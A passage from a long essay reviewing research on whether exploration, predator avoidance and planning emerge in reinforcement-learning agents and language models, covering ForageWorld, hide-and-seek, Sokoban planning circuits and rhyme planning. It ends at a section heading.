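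Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial features of one program for the theory behind it, and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, rejected this. They worried about several of the changes Botvinick and Plaut had made to the network to meet the criticisms, and asked why nobody had checked how those changes would interact. The complaint is reasonable, because if each failure leads to a separate repair, the repairs might not all work in the same network, and the claim that recurrent networks in general could control such behavior becomes hard to test.

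The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. In their reply, Botvinick and Plaut agreed that people have two interacting systems, one for habits and one for pursuing goals, and they meant their network as a model of habits. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013), in *The Goal Circuit Model*, then combined the two approaches by adding an input that represents current goals to a recurrent network like Botvinick and Plaut's. This input can steer the network when a task is new or something unexpected happens, such as finding a packet already open. As the network practises a routine, it depends less on the goal input, until it can perform the routine without it.

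That model suggests a different role for levels from the one in Cooper and Shallice's original program. A person may need explicit goals to put together a long routine and to change it later, but not to carry it out as usual. However, the goals in the model were designed in.

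## Whether exploring and avoiding enemies appear without being rewarded directly

Researchers have put learning agents without built-in levels into several large, dangerous worlds and watched them explore, hide and flee. If long strategies need built-in levels, these agents should have done little better than wander about. How far the results support the emergence view depends on what the researchers supplied and what happened when they took some of it away.

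### A forager rewarded for staying healthy

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues introduce ForageWorld, a simulated landscape for studying learning agents the way biologists study animals. The landscape is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It eats cows, which live in scattered patches that run out as it eats and refill slowly, and drinks from lakes, which never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent must also sleep, but it can do so only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep. Each time it dies, it starts again in a new arena with food and water in new places.

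At every step the agent receives this reward:

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The 5 is half the maximum, and sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With all four needs above half, the agent gets 0.5 per step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it gets a positive reward only then, but their formula still gives it 0.3 with one need below half and 0.1 with two. The formula has no term for covering new ground, remembering food or keeping away from predators.

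The agent has a single, non-hierarchical policy, a recurrent network with 512 memory units. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. After 3 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the weights and watched the agent in new arenas. With the weights frozen, anything the agent picked up about a new arena had to be held in the activity of its memory units.

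In a new arena, the agent first loops out from its starting point and back, each time in a new direction. The loops widen until the agent has covered most of the arena. It then travels directly between patches of food it has already found, with occasional detours through new ground. Ants searching for a lost nest make similar widening loops, as do bees on their first flights.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, write that they did not expect this exploration, because the learning objective contained no incentive to explore beyond the demands of survival. But their settings do include PPO's usual small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, which is an incentive to try things. That bonus would make an agent jitter, but it doesn't explain why the agent walks in loops.

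The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices that five trained agents made among remembered patches. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. They also avoided patches where they had met predators, but this was a much weaker effect than that of cows. The coefficient for predators was −0.09, compared with 0.53 for cows and −0.60 for the time since the last visit. If these variables share a scale, as their nearly equal standard errors suggest, one more unit of predators lowers the odds of a return by about 9%, while one more unit of cows raises them by about 70%.

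### An abrupt change, and a possible confound

Early in training, the agents spent long periods near their starting point, a habit that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "fishing". Around training iteration 20,000, or about 1.3 billion steps, they abruptly began to travel farther, make better trade-offs between food and water, and build many more tools. They also began gradually to defend themselves better against predators.

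This jump may not mark the moment when a strategy came together, because the network may have been pruned at the same point. Pruning means deleting the smallest weights in a network, in this case about 90% of them. The baseline settings list a "prune step" of 20,000, which coincides with the jump if it counts the same iterations. Pruned and unpruned agents ended up performing about equally well, so pruning can't be necessary for the final behaviour, but it could still have affected the timing of the jump. A jump at the same point in unpruned agents would rule that out.

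### What the forager could and couldn't do without

The reward has no term for predators, but it depends on health, which predators reduce. An otherwise healthy agent loses 0.2 per step while its health is below half, and it loses far more if it dies. With the researchers' discount rate of 0.99, an endless stream of the full reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Dying can therefore lose a healthy agent up to a hundred steps' worth of full reward, one of the largest losses in its world. The avoidance is much like the corridor agent's, since the designer set the penalty for contact and the agent learned how to stay away.

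The looping search is better evidence for emergence. The agent isn't directly penalized for not knowing the arena, and exploring is rewarded only later, when it leads to food the agent wouldn't otherwise have found.

The researchers also changed parts of the set-up and retrained the agent:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No recurrent memory | The agent gets stuck in small local loops and dies much sooner |
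| 64 memory units instead of 512 | Much worse performance |
| No training in predicting its own position | Worse performance in large arenas but not in small ones |
| No ability to harm predators | Similar movements and similar survival, so the agent mainly evades predators and doesn't depend on fighting them |
| Sight only of the squares ahead | The agent explores farther at an earlier stage of training, and searches more densely |

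The third row casts the most doubt on the claim that survival alone produced the strategy. Besides learning to earn reward, the standard agent learned to predict its position relative to its starting point, and training used the true position to correct its predictions. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the agent needed this privileged information, as well as many copies of the environment running in parallel, to succeed. However, the agent never received its position as an input, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that most animals track their location in some way.

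It is unclear how much the extra lesson shaped the loops. The 2025 paper reports that removing it had little effect on the agent's movements, whereas the 2026 article says it "induces complex, animal-like behavior". The researchers suggest that coding position relative to the start may help explain why the agent keeps returning there. If so, the designers are partly responsible for at least the return half of each loop.

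Training the agent to predict its position changed what its network encoded. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained probes, simple models that read information from the network's activity, to estimate the agent's position from its 512 memory units. The probes did better than chance for positions up to 50–100 steps in the past and future, even late in an episode when they had been fitted only to the earlier part. They could recover position relative to the starting point, but not relative to the direction the agent was facing. Without the position-prediction objective, they did no better than chance.

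So the readable map came from an objective the designers added, not from the reward for survival. The researchers take the forecasts of future position as a sign of planning. They may be right, but an agent that knows its position and has regular habits will also carry information about where it will be fifty steps later, even without planning the route.

### Prey that are cautious, and prey that aren't

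Another obvious part to remove is the predator itself. Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022), in *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, trained simulated prey in a walled arena where good points earned 1, bad points cost 0.2 and capture cost 1. The predator followed two fixed rules: wander at random, and chase any prey in view. One group of prey trained with the predator and one without it. Both then faced the predator in fifty test runs, with these average results:

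| | Trained with the predator | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | 73 | 102 |
| Good points | 779 | 1,477 |
| Bad points | 707 | 505 |

The predator caught the inexperienced prey 40% more often, but the experienced prey may simply have been less active rather than having learned to avoid it. The inexperienced prey picked up a third more points in total, good and bad, and the two groups were caught at almost the same rate per point picked up (0.049 and 0.052). The experienced prey also scored much lower overall by the designers' own measure, so if they were more cautious, it didn't improve their results.

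Olmez and colleagues also went through recordings frame by frame and found prey that hid behind a barrier or dodged so that the predator ran into a wall. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked them out by eye, and they concede one apparent case of cooperation may have been coincidence.

In another experiment, a direct penalty for capture produced little caution. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, had eight thirsty mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. They then trained an agent in a simulation of the same arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for an air blast. Unlike the forager, this agent learned a model of its world and used it to plan.

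The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the agent about 80%, but they used very different strategies. The mice waited near the entrance, and about 70% of their paths followed the walls. The agent took direct routes, none of which followed the walls, and visited 21% of the arena, compared with 77% for the mice. Han and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation.

A simpler explanation may be that the penalty for capture was too small to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose that a direct run succeeds 80% of the time and a careful one 86%. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, the direct run is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the careful one 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. At a discount factor of 0.99, nineteen extra steps of waiting are enough to bring the careful run below 0.6. If the penalty were 5 instead, the direct run would be worth −0.2 and the careful one 0.16, and the agent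 should be willing to wait. On these numbers, the agent behaved sensibly given its small penalty, whereas capture usually meant death for the ancestors of mice.

Han and colleagues got more mouse-like behaviour by multiplying the penalties in the agent's stored memories by 200, which in effect increased the penalty for capture. The agent then took more varied paths and followed walls, but it still didn't wait. To make it wait, they added a penalty for actions whose value is uncertain. With both changes, the overlap between the places the agent and mice visited rose from 21% to 86%. An intrinsic reward for avoiding surprises made little difference.

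### Six strategies in a game of hide-and-seek

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2019, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents also received a penalty for straying too far from the play area. They could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but no reward depended on touching these objects. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

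The teams went through six strategies, each an answer to the one before. The accompanying paper by Baker and colleagues gives rough episode counts for most of them:

1. Hiders run away and seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders build shelters out of boxes.
3. After another 75 million, seekers use ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million later, hiders lock the ramps out of reach.
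5. After some 380 million in all, seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter.
6. Hiders lock the boxes too before the seekers can use them.

OpenAI had not known that its environment allowed some of these strategies. Hiding itself was hardly emergent, since hiders were rewarded for being hidden. But the reward had no term for shelters or ramps. The designers also didn't have to invent progressively harder tasks, because when one team found a good strategy, the other began to lose reward and had something new to learn.

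The later strategies also depended on the batch size, which is the amount of experience that goes into each update. Agents trained with batches of 32,000 or more learned the fourth strategy, locking up the ramps, but those trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never did in the episodes available to them. The game and the reward were the same in every case, so nobody could have predicted from a description of the task alone whether hiders would learn this strategy.

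OpenAI then replaced the game with an intrinsic reward for reaching states the agents had rarely visited. These agents moved objects about without apparent purpose. The more detail the definition of a state included, the less often the agents used objects in ways that looked meaningful. This is a reason for caution about novelty bonuses, but the comparison favours hide-and-seek, because the observers were looking for behaviour that made sense to humans and only the hide-and-seek agents had been given a human game.

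The skills were also narrower than they looked. On new tasks, such as building something to a plan, agents with hide-and-seek experience often did better than agents without it, but only slightly. An agent that had built shelters precisely in the game couldn't readily use that skill elsewhere, so it would be an overstatement to say it knew how to build.

### Herds that nobody rewarded

Later studies with many agents have asked whether animals might group together for a similar reason. Earlier simulations often rewarded agents for staying near their neighbours or matching their direction, so they rewarded grouping directly. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave prey −1 for contact with a predator and the predator +1. There were small penalties for moving and turning, and for hitting a wall in the versions with walls. Each agent could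 perceive the positions and directions of the six nearest prey and the six nearest predators.

With predators around, the prey moved closer together and turned to face the same way. Without predators, they still faced the same way but didn't move closer together, and they swirled when enclosed by walls. Prey retrained without input about which way their neighbours were facing still lined up, which is surprising because matching neighbours' heading is a standard rule in hand-written models of flocks. The coordination disappeared when prey were retrained without input about relative positions.

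To see why the prey gathered, Mi and colleagues placed an invisible test prey at every point in the arena and recorded how sharply the policy would turn it. The turning changed abruptly along the lines where two predators are equally close. The actual prey headed for these lines and moved along them. When the predators moved, the lines shifted and the prey followed. Prey on either side of a line turn away from the nearer predator, so they end up between the two.

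On this account, each prey animal tries to keep away from predators, and the prey gather because the same places are safest for all of them, not because they seek each other's company. The explanation is satisfying because it derives the herd's behaviour from that of a single animal, but it doesn't explain the alignment without predators. Turning was penalised ten times as heavily as speeding up, which may have contributed to that alignment by encouraging straight paths.

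The same paper shows how easily "simple rewards" can hide a designed strategy. In its other task, robots spread out to fill a shape such as a star, and one of the three conditions for earning any reward was to explore the empty regions effectively. Mi and colleagues praise the robots' capacity to explore unoccupied areas autonomously, but the designers had built that exploration into the reward.

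*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) takes a similar approach to animals looking for food. Grouping isn't rewarded directly, but the designers supplied a cue that makes it worthwhile. Each agent can see when another agent in its field of view has recently found a target, which gives it a reason to approach.

### A robot arm with one distant goal

Hiders and seekers push each other on, and prey have predators to react to. A robot arm alone at a table has neither. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated arm a single observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and no reward of any kind, even for succeeding. It learns as follows:

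- A part of the agent called the critic looks at the agent's own past attempts. Given a state and an action, it learns to pick out a state that really did come later from a batch of other states.
- To do this, it turns each state and action into one list of numbers and each possible later state into another. It scores a pair of lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.
- The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for a given goal. In training it practises on many goals taken from past experience, but whenever the agent collects new experience, it aims at the one final goal.

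Liu and colleagues write that they expected this to work poorly. The critic's scores for the goal are meaningless until the agent has reached it, and no part of the method seems to drive exploration.

Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the three arm tasks. The new agent put a lid on a box for the first time after 3,197 attempts on average, moved the block to the correct bin after 9,329 and pushed a peg into a hole after 15,895. Long before these successes, it had learned to move its hand around, then to push the object, then to pick it up. It also did things that looked like play, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Agents that differed only in their random seeds found different solutions. One slid the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another picked it up and dropped it gently.

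More help from the designers often made the agent perform worse. It succeeded less often when people supplied a range of easier goals for collecting experience. It also did worse when the policy practised only on the final goal. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists with a single network that took in everything at once, the method stopped exploring effectively, so the exploration seemed to depend on the lists.

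However, the agent has no general tendency to explore. When the researchers gave it an unreachable goal in a maze, it apparently tried to reach it, got stuck and left much of the maze unvisited.

### Why it explores

A year later, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explained the exploration in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the policy behaves as if it were rewarded at each state according to how similar that state's list is to the goal's. At first, nearly all states have similar lists, so almost every state looks like the goal. Learning then changes the lists of the states the agent visits.

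For example, suppose the goal's list is (1, 0), and the agent has visited two states with the lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 to the goal, and their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. Training the critic to distinguish the visited states lowers their similarity to each other. If every list must keep a length of 1, this similarity can fall to −1, which the two states reach at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their similarity to the goal is then 0. A state the agent has never visited still has a similarity of 0.8 to the goal, so the agent goes there next.

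Visited places become unattractive as a side effect of the critic's training rather than by design. The part of each state's list that resembles the goal doesn't help tell visited states apart, so training removes it to make room for information that does. Once the agent reaches the goal, the effect reverses. The goal is now a state that actually followed those on the successful path, so training makes them more similar to it and the agent returns the same way.

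This is close to the greedy slot-machine agent with optimistic starting values, which tried both arms because each gave less reward than the agent's estimate. A programmer chose that agent's starting values, whereas an untrained critic happens to produce the high starting similarity.

Bastankhah and colleagues also built a version without neural networks, for a small maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and found that the exploration comes from having to describe many states with short lists of numbers. This is evidence against the idea that such behaviour is an unexplained product of large networks. However, their proof relies on lists of fixed length, which the agent trained by Liu and colleagues did not have, so strictly speaking it explains a close relative of that agent.

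Designers can also build exploration in, using almost the same parts. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), the agent also learns to match states and actions with what comes later, but the designers reverse the sign of the matching score and use it as an intrinsic reward. The agent then gets more reward where the future is harder to predict from the present. Both agents explore as a result of comparing lists of numbers, but only the second is given a reward for exploring.

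The network still affects which movements an agent learns. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same family of methods, again without rewards, but with far deeper networks than usual. New movements appeared at certain depths. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards its goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze, a humanoid with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall. The designers changed the number of layers but didn't specify any of these movements, and they couldn't have predicted from the number alone that walking would begin at 16 layers.

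### Exploring because it pays later

An agent with memory can have another reason to explore, one that doesn't depend on disappointment or a bonus. Suppose it plays a long series of two-armed slot machines, with ten pulls on each. The first arm always pays 1. The second arm pays 3 every time on a quarter of the machines and nothing on the rest.

Always pulling the first arm earns 10 per machine. An agent that tries the second arm once, stays if it pays and otherwise goes back to the first earns 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9 = 14.25 on average. Updates that only increase total reward will therefore favour trying the second arm first. An observer would call this exploring, although the agent is rewarded only for what the arms pay.

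Researchers call this meta-learning because slow weight updates across many tasks produce a network that learns quickly within each task while its weights stay fixed. In 2016, Duan and colleagues and, independently, Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent agents this way. The agents learned to try the arms of a new slot machine before settling on one.

This behaviour depends on three conditions. If the second arm's payout changed at random on every pull, the agent would learn nothing useful from trying it and should never pull it, since it pays only 0.75 on average and the first arm pays 1. If the agent had no memory, it couldn't act on what it found. And if training judged each pull only by its own payout, the second arm would again look worse than the first.

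*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tested these three conditions by removing them. Agents that only tried to earn reward learned to seek information, provided that the environment had recurring structure and the agents had enough memory. The third condition, giving an early action credit for rewards that come much later, was unnecessary in some cases but still mattered in longer, more complex tasks.

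The exception makes sense if the agent acts on a random sample of what an arm might pay instead of on the average. In the example, it would sample a payout of 3 for the second arm a quarter of the time, and pull it. Over ten pulls, it would try that arm on about 94% of the machines without considering later rewards. The paper describes this exploration as coming "for free". That slightly overstates the case, because acting on random samples is a well-known way to make agents explore, and it gives the agent a source of random choice even if nobody labelled it an exploration rule.

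The forager fits this pattern well. Its arenas differ in layout but always have patches that run out and refill, so a search that worked in one arena is likely to work in the next. It has a memory, and without it the agent went round in small circles. Its training also gives early steps credit for later rewards, discounted so that a meal a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third of its value. Nobody has reported training it in a single fixed arena, where the same reward should produce an agent that walks straight to the food without looping.

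## Whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the strategy

An observer who says that an agent plans its route may only be summarising its moves, or may be describing a plan that the network computes in advance and then acts on. In familiar surroundings both readings predict the same behaviour, and for Dennett a description that predicts well enough doesn't need a matching structure inside the agent. Finding out whether that structure exists requires looking inside the network.

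### Reading a state and changing it

A network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and turns those into an action. For each possible answer, a typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. If the probe is usually right in situations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information. An experimenter can go further by intervening, which means changing the activations while the network is running and watching what the agent does.

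Suppose a network version of the corridor agent has two internal units that both hold the distance to the enemy, but only the first is connected to the output. A probe can read the distance perfectly from either unit. Changing the first unit from 2 to 20 might stop the agent from retreating, whereas changing the second has no effect. Probing alone therefore can't show which unit affects the agent's behavior.

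A probe can also succeed when the agent has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. And a flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself from raw information about the situation, so researchers usually train a second probe on the agent's input for comparison.

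Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any behaviour. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires an edit to change the targeted information without broadly corrupting the rest, and to have different effects from random edits.

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

The best-studied case is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. It isn't rewarded for planning, and its learning is model-free, so nobody gave it a model of the game or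 a search procedure.

Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, comes from work by Guez and colleagues in 2019. The version that most of the studies use works like this:

- Each of its three layers keeps 32 memory values for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next.
- A layer updates the values for a square from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. It also receives a summary of the whole board.
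- The three layers run three times before each move, which makes nine rounds of computation in a row.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

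They guessed that the network might store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for either. Their smallest probes used only the network's 32 values for one square. In the second layer, these probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. A single square of the raw board carries very little information about the future, so it is fairer to compare probes that use a three-by-three patch of squares. These larger probes scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the network's values and 0.40 to 0.42 on the raw board.

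When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as left on the next step and up on the one after. Probes for such a list did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board, even though they could use a whole layer at once. The agent's plan therefore seems to include the routes but not the step at which each move will happen.

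The agent forms several routes at once over several rounds, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. In another, the leftmost box's route switched to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

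### Sending the agent the long way round

The network might still not use any of this information. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

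| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, presumably because almost any disturbance can spoil the short route and these levels have only one other route. Their success varied greatly from one pattern to the next. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, since random patterns hardly ever produced it.

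Another set of levels gives better evidence, because the edits made the agent play better, which is harder than making it play worse. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of the 200 levels when it had to move immediately, but most of them when it could stand still first. Adding the correct arrow to its activations let it solve levels without waiting. To replace that thinking time, the edit had to supply something the network would otherwise have computed.

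Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own copy of the DRC. They tried to redirect single moves on standard difficult levels rather than purpose-built ones. In the "best case", an attempt counts as successful if at least one alternative direction works, excluding directions that would obviously get a box stuck.

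| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Average effect of changing it | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Next box to move | 74% | 5.5% | 15% |
| Next target to fill | 54% | 4.6% | 13% |

The middle two rows show why probes aren't enough. The probes predict the agent's direction and its next box fairly well, yet changing what they read has little effect. The agent's walking seems to follow mostly from its plans for the boxes. This explains part of the gap between the 7% here and the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues got for the agent's path. Their levels had a section where the agent walked without pushing anything.

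### Walking in circles before starting

The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured the circles because they give the network more rounds of computation before an irreversible push.

Several experiments support them. The box probe's predictions scored 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes, and then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original route for at least the next thirty steps in at least 60% of levels. Agents retrained with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving replaced many of their circles with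 waits.

So "it takes time to think" describes the agent better than "it dithers", and predictions based on the first description came true. But this doesn't show that the agent knows it needs time. Circles that happened to prevent bad pushes would have earned more reward, so the updates would have made them more frequent whether or not the agent knew this.

Extra time helps the agent mainly on levels that an early push can make unsolvable. Waiting for six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only when it waited, it had otherwise been placing its first box about four steps too early.

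The capacity to plan appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that the copies with more readable arrows also gained more from standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps, and most of the benefit from standing still had appeared by 70 million. On medium levels that benefit later shrank a little, perhaps because the agent had learned when to pause by itself.

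### Local rules that build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how the network forms its routes, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Instead of using probes, they inspected each of the network's 96 channels. A channel is one of the 32 values that a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. They found that 59 of the channels carry the routes. Many of these stand for a single direction, so a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

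When the researchers wiped the memory of those 59 channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference. Directly editing the agent-direction channels redirected the agent 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the earlier probe, which had also given weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as them.

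The routes come from a few local rules in the network's weights:

1. The squares next to boxes and targets start with some activity in the directions that might be useful.
2. In each round, activity spreads to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it.
4. Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one wins.

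The team confirmed the fourth rule by cutting the connections between two competing channels, after which both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the spreading by a factor of 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks they trained from different random starts.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, which makes sense when every step reduces its reward, but this apparent preference doesn't come from comparing their lengths. The activity in the route channels doesn't record length or lost reward. Suppose that two routes of four and eight squares each grow by one square per round from both ends. The short one joins up after two rounds. The long one would need four, but by then the short one has suppressed it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths,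 which an agent that compared lengths shouldn't do. Similarly, the agent tends to go straight on where it can because activity spreads more weakly around corners.

The plan corresponds to something inside the agent. Local rules produce a route before the agent moves, and that route then steers the agent. Being produced by local rules doesn't by itself make the plan less real, since any computation consists of small steps. The preference has no such counterpart, because the agent contains no record of route lengths.

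It is less clear whether the network evaluates plans. In 2024 the team looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the best. In 2025 the team found two routes active at once, with one suppressing the other. It now describes the activity in the route channels as similar to an action value, and calls the network a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. That label seems fair if erasing blocked routes counts as evaluation, though erasing routes is much cruder than "evaluation" suggests.

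### How much the grid helped

One objection is that the DRC's design favours this result. The network has a set of memory values for each square of the board, connects neighbouring squares, and runs several rounds of computation before each move. A route in such a network almost has to be a chain of neighbouring squares. Nobody wrote the spreading rules or rewarded the arrows, but the designers chose an architecture that makes such rules easy to learn.

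Less specialised networks show some of the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with nine layers that each ran only once per move, as in an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of new levels and did better when it waited, and they could read and change its arrows. They also tried a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory from one move to the next. Its box arrows improved over roughly the first ten blocks and its agent arrows over the first sixteen, as if later layers served the same purpose as later rounds. Interventions also worked on the ResNet, although the patterns had to be four times as strong.

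Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found readable box plans in a ResNet, with a score of 84.5%. That network computes its plan from scratch at each step, so waiting or walking in circles doesn't help it. Repeated rounds and memory are therefore not necessary for a plan, but they explain why agents that have them can benefit from extra thinking time.

All these networks keep the layout of the board, so studying them doesn't fully answer the complaint. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the arrows they had found in Sokoban. Using probes, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next sixteen steps, which is perhaps as far ahead as is worth planning when the ghosts keep moving. These results are preliminary and come from probes. Bush and colleagues say it is still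 an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Rhymes chosen early or late

The same question applies to language models, which also learn through many small updates. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes them as learning their own strategies during training. In one example, the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

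Anthropic's researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than choosing it at the last word. (A feature here is a pattern of activity, extracted by a second network, that usually stands for one concept.) Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that adding a planned word made the line end with that word in 70% of 25 poems, but that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

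Hanna and Ameisen think a plan should both cause the planned word and shape the words before it to fit. They tested both with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to produce "an" before "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably produced "an" where it was needed. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it much more likely. These changes had almost no effect on "a", which is more common and which the models produce by default.

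That plan spans two words. In couplets, the same models often chose a rhyme in advance but did not shape the line to fit it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give the clearest example of information that is present but unused. They tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, more accurately in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other poem's rhyme. The swap had almost no effect in any other model, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

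Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which they can access at any later point. The line break presumably contains the rhyme only because it can access that word too. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network, and five components account for most of the transfer. The 63% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of rhymes, with results between 40% and 90%, but Gemma-3-27B still clearly differs from the other models.

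Smaller models seem to improvise. The 2025 study *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, and the model answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but the researchers found no plan behind it, so it would be wrong to describe the model as having planned the rhyme. Their working hypothesis is that cues from the sound and the subject combine late in the line to select the word.

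Jacopin looked for plans in four models of about that size or smaller. Adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts but did not change the rhyme. These features directly promote a word, so they might have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. This is good evidence against a plan at the line break in these models, but only weak evidence about the far larger ones now in use.

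### Telling a plan from a description of one

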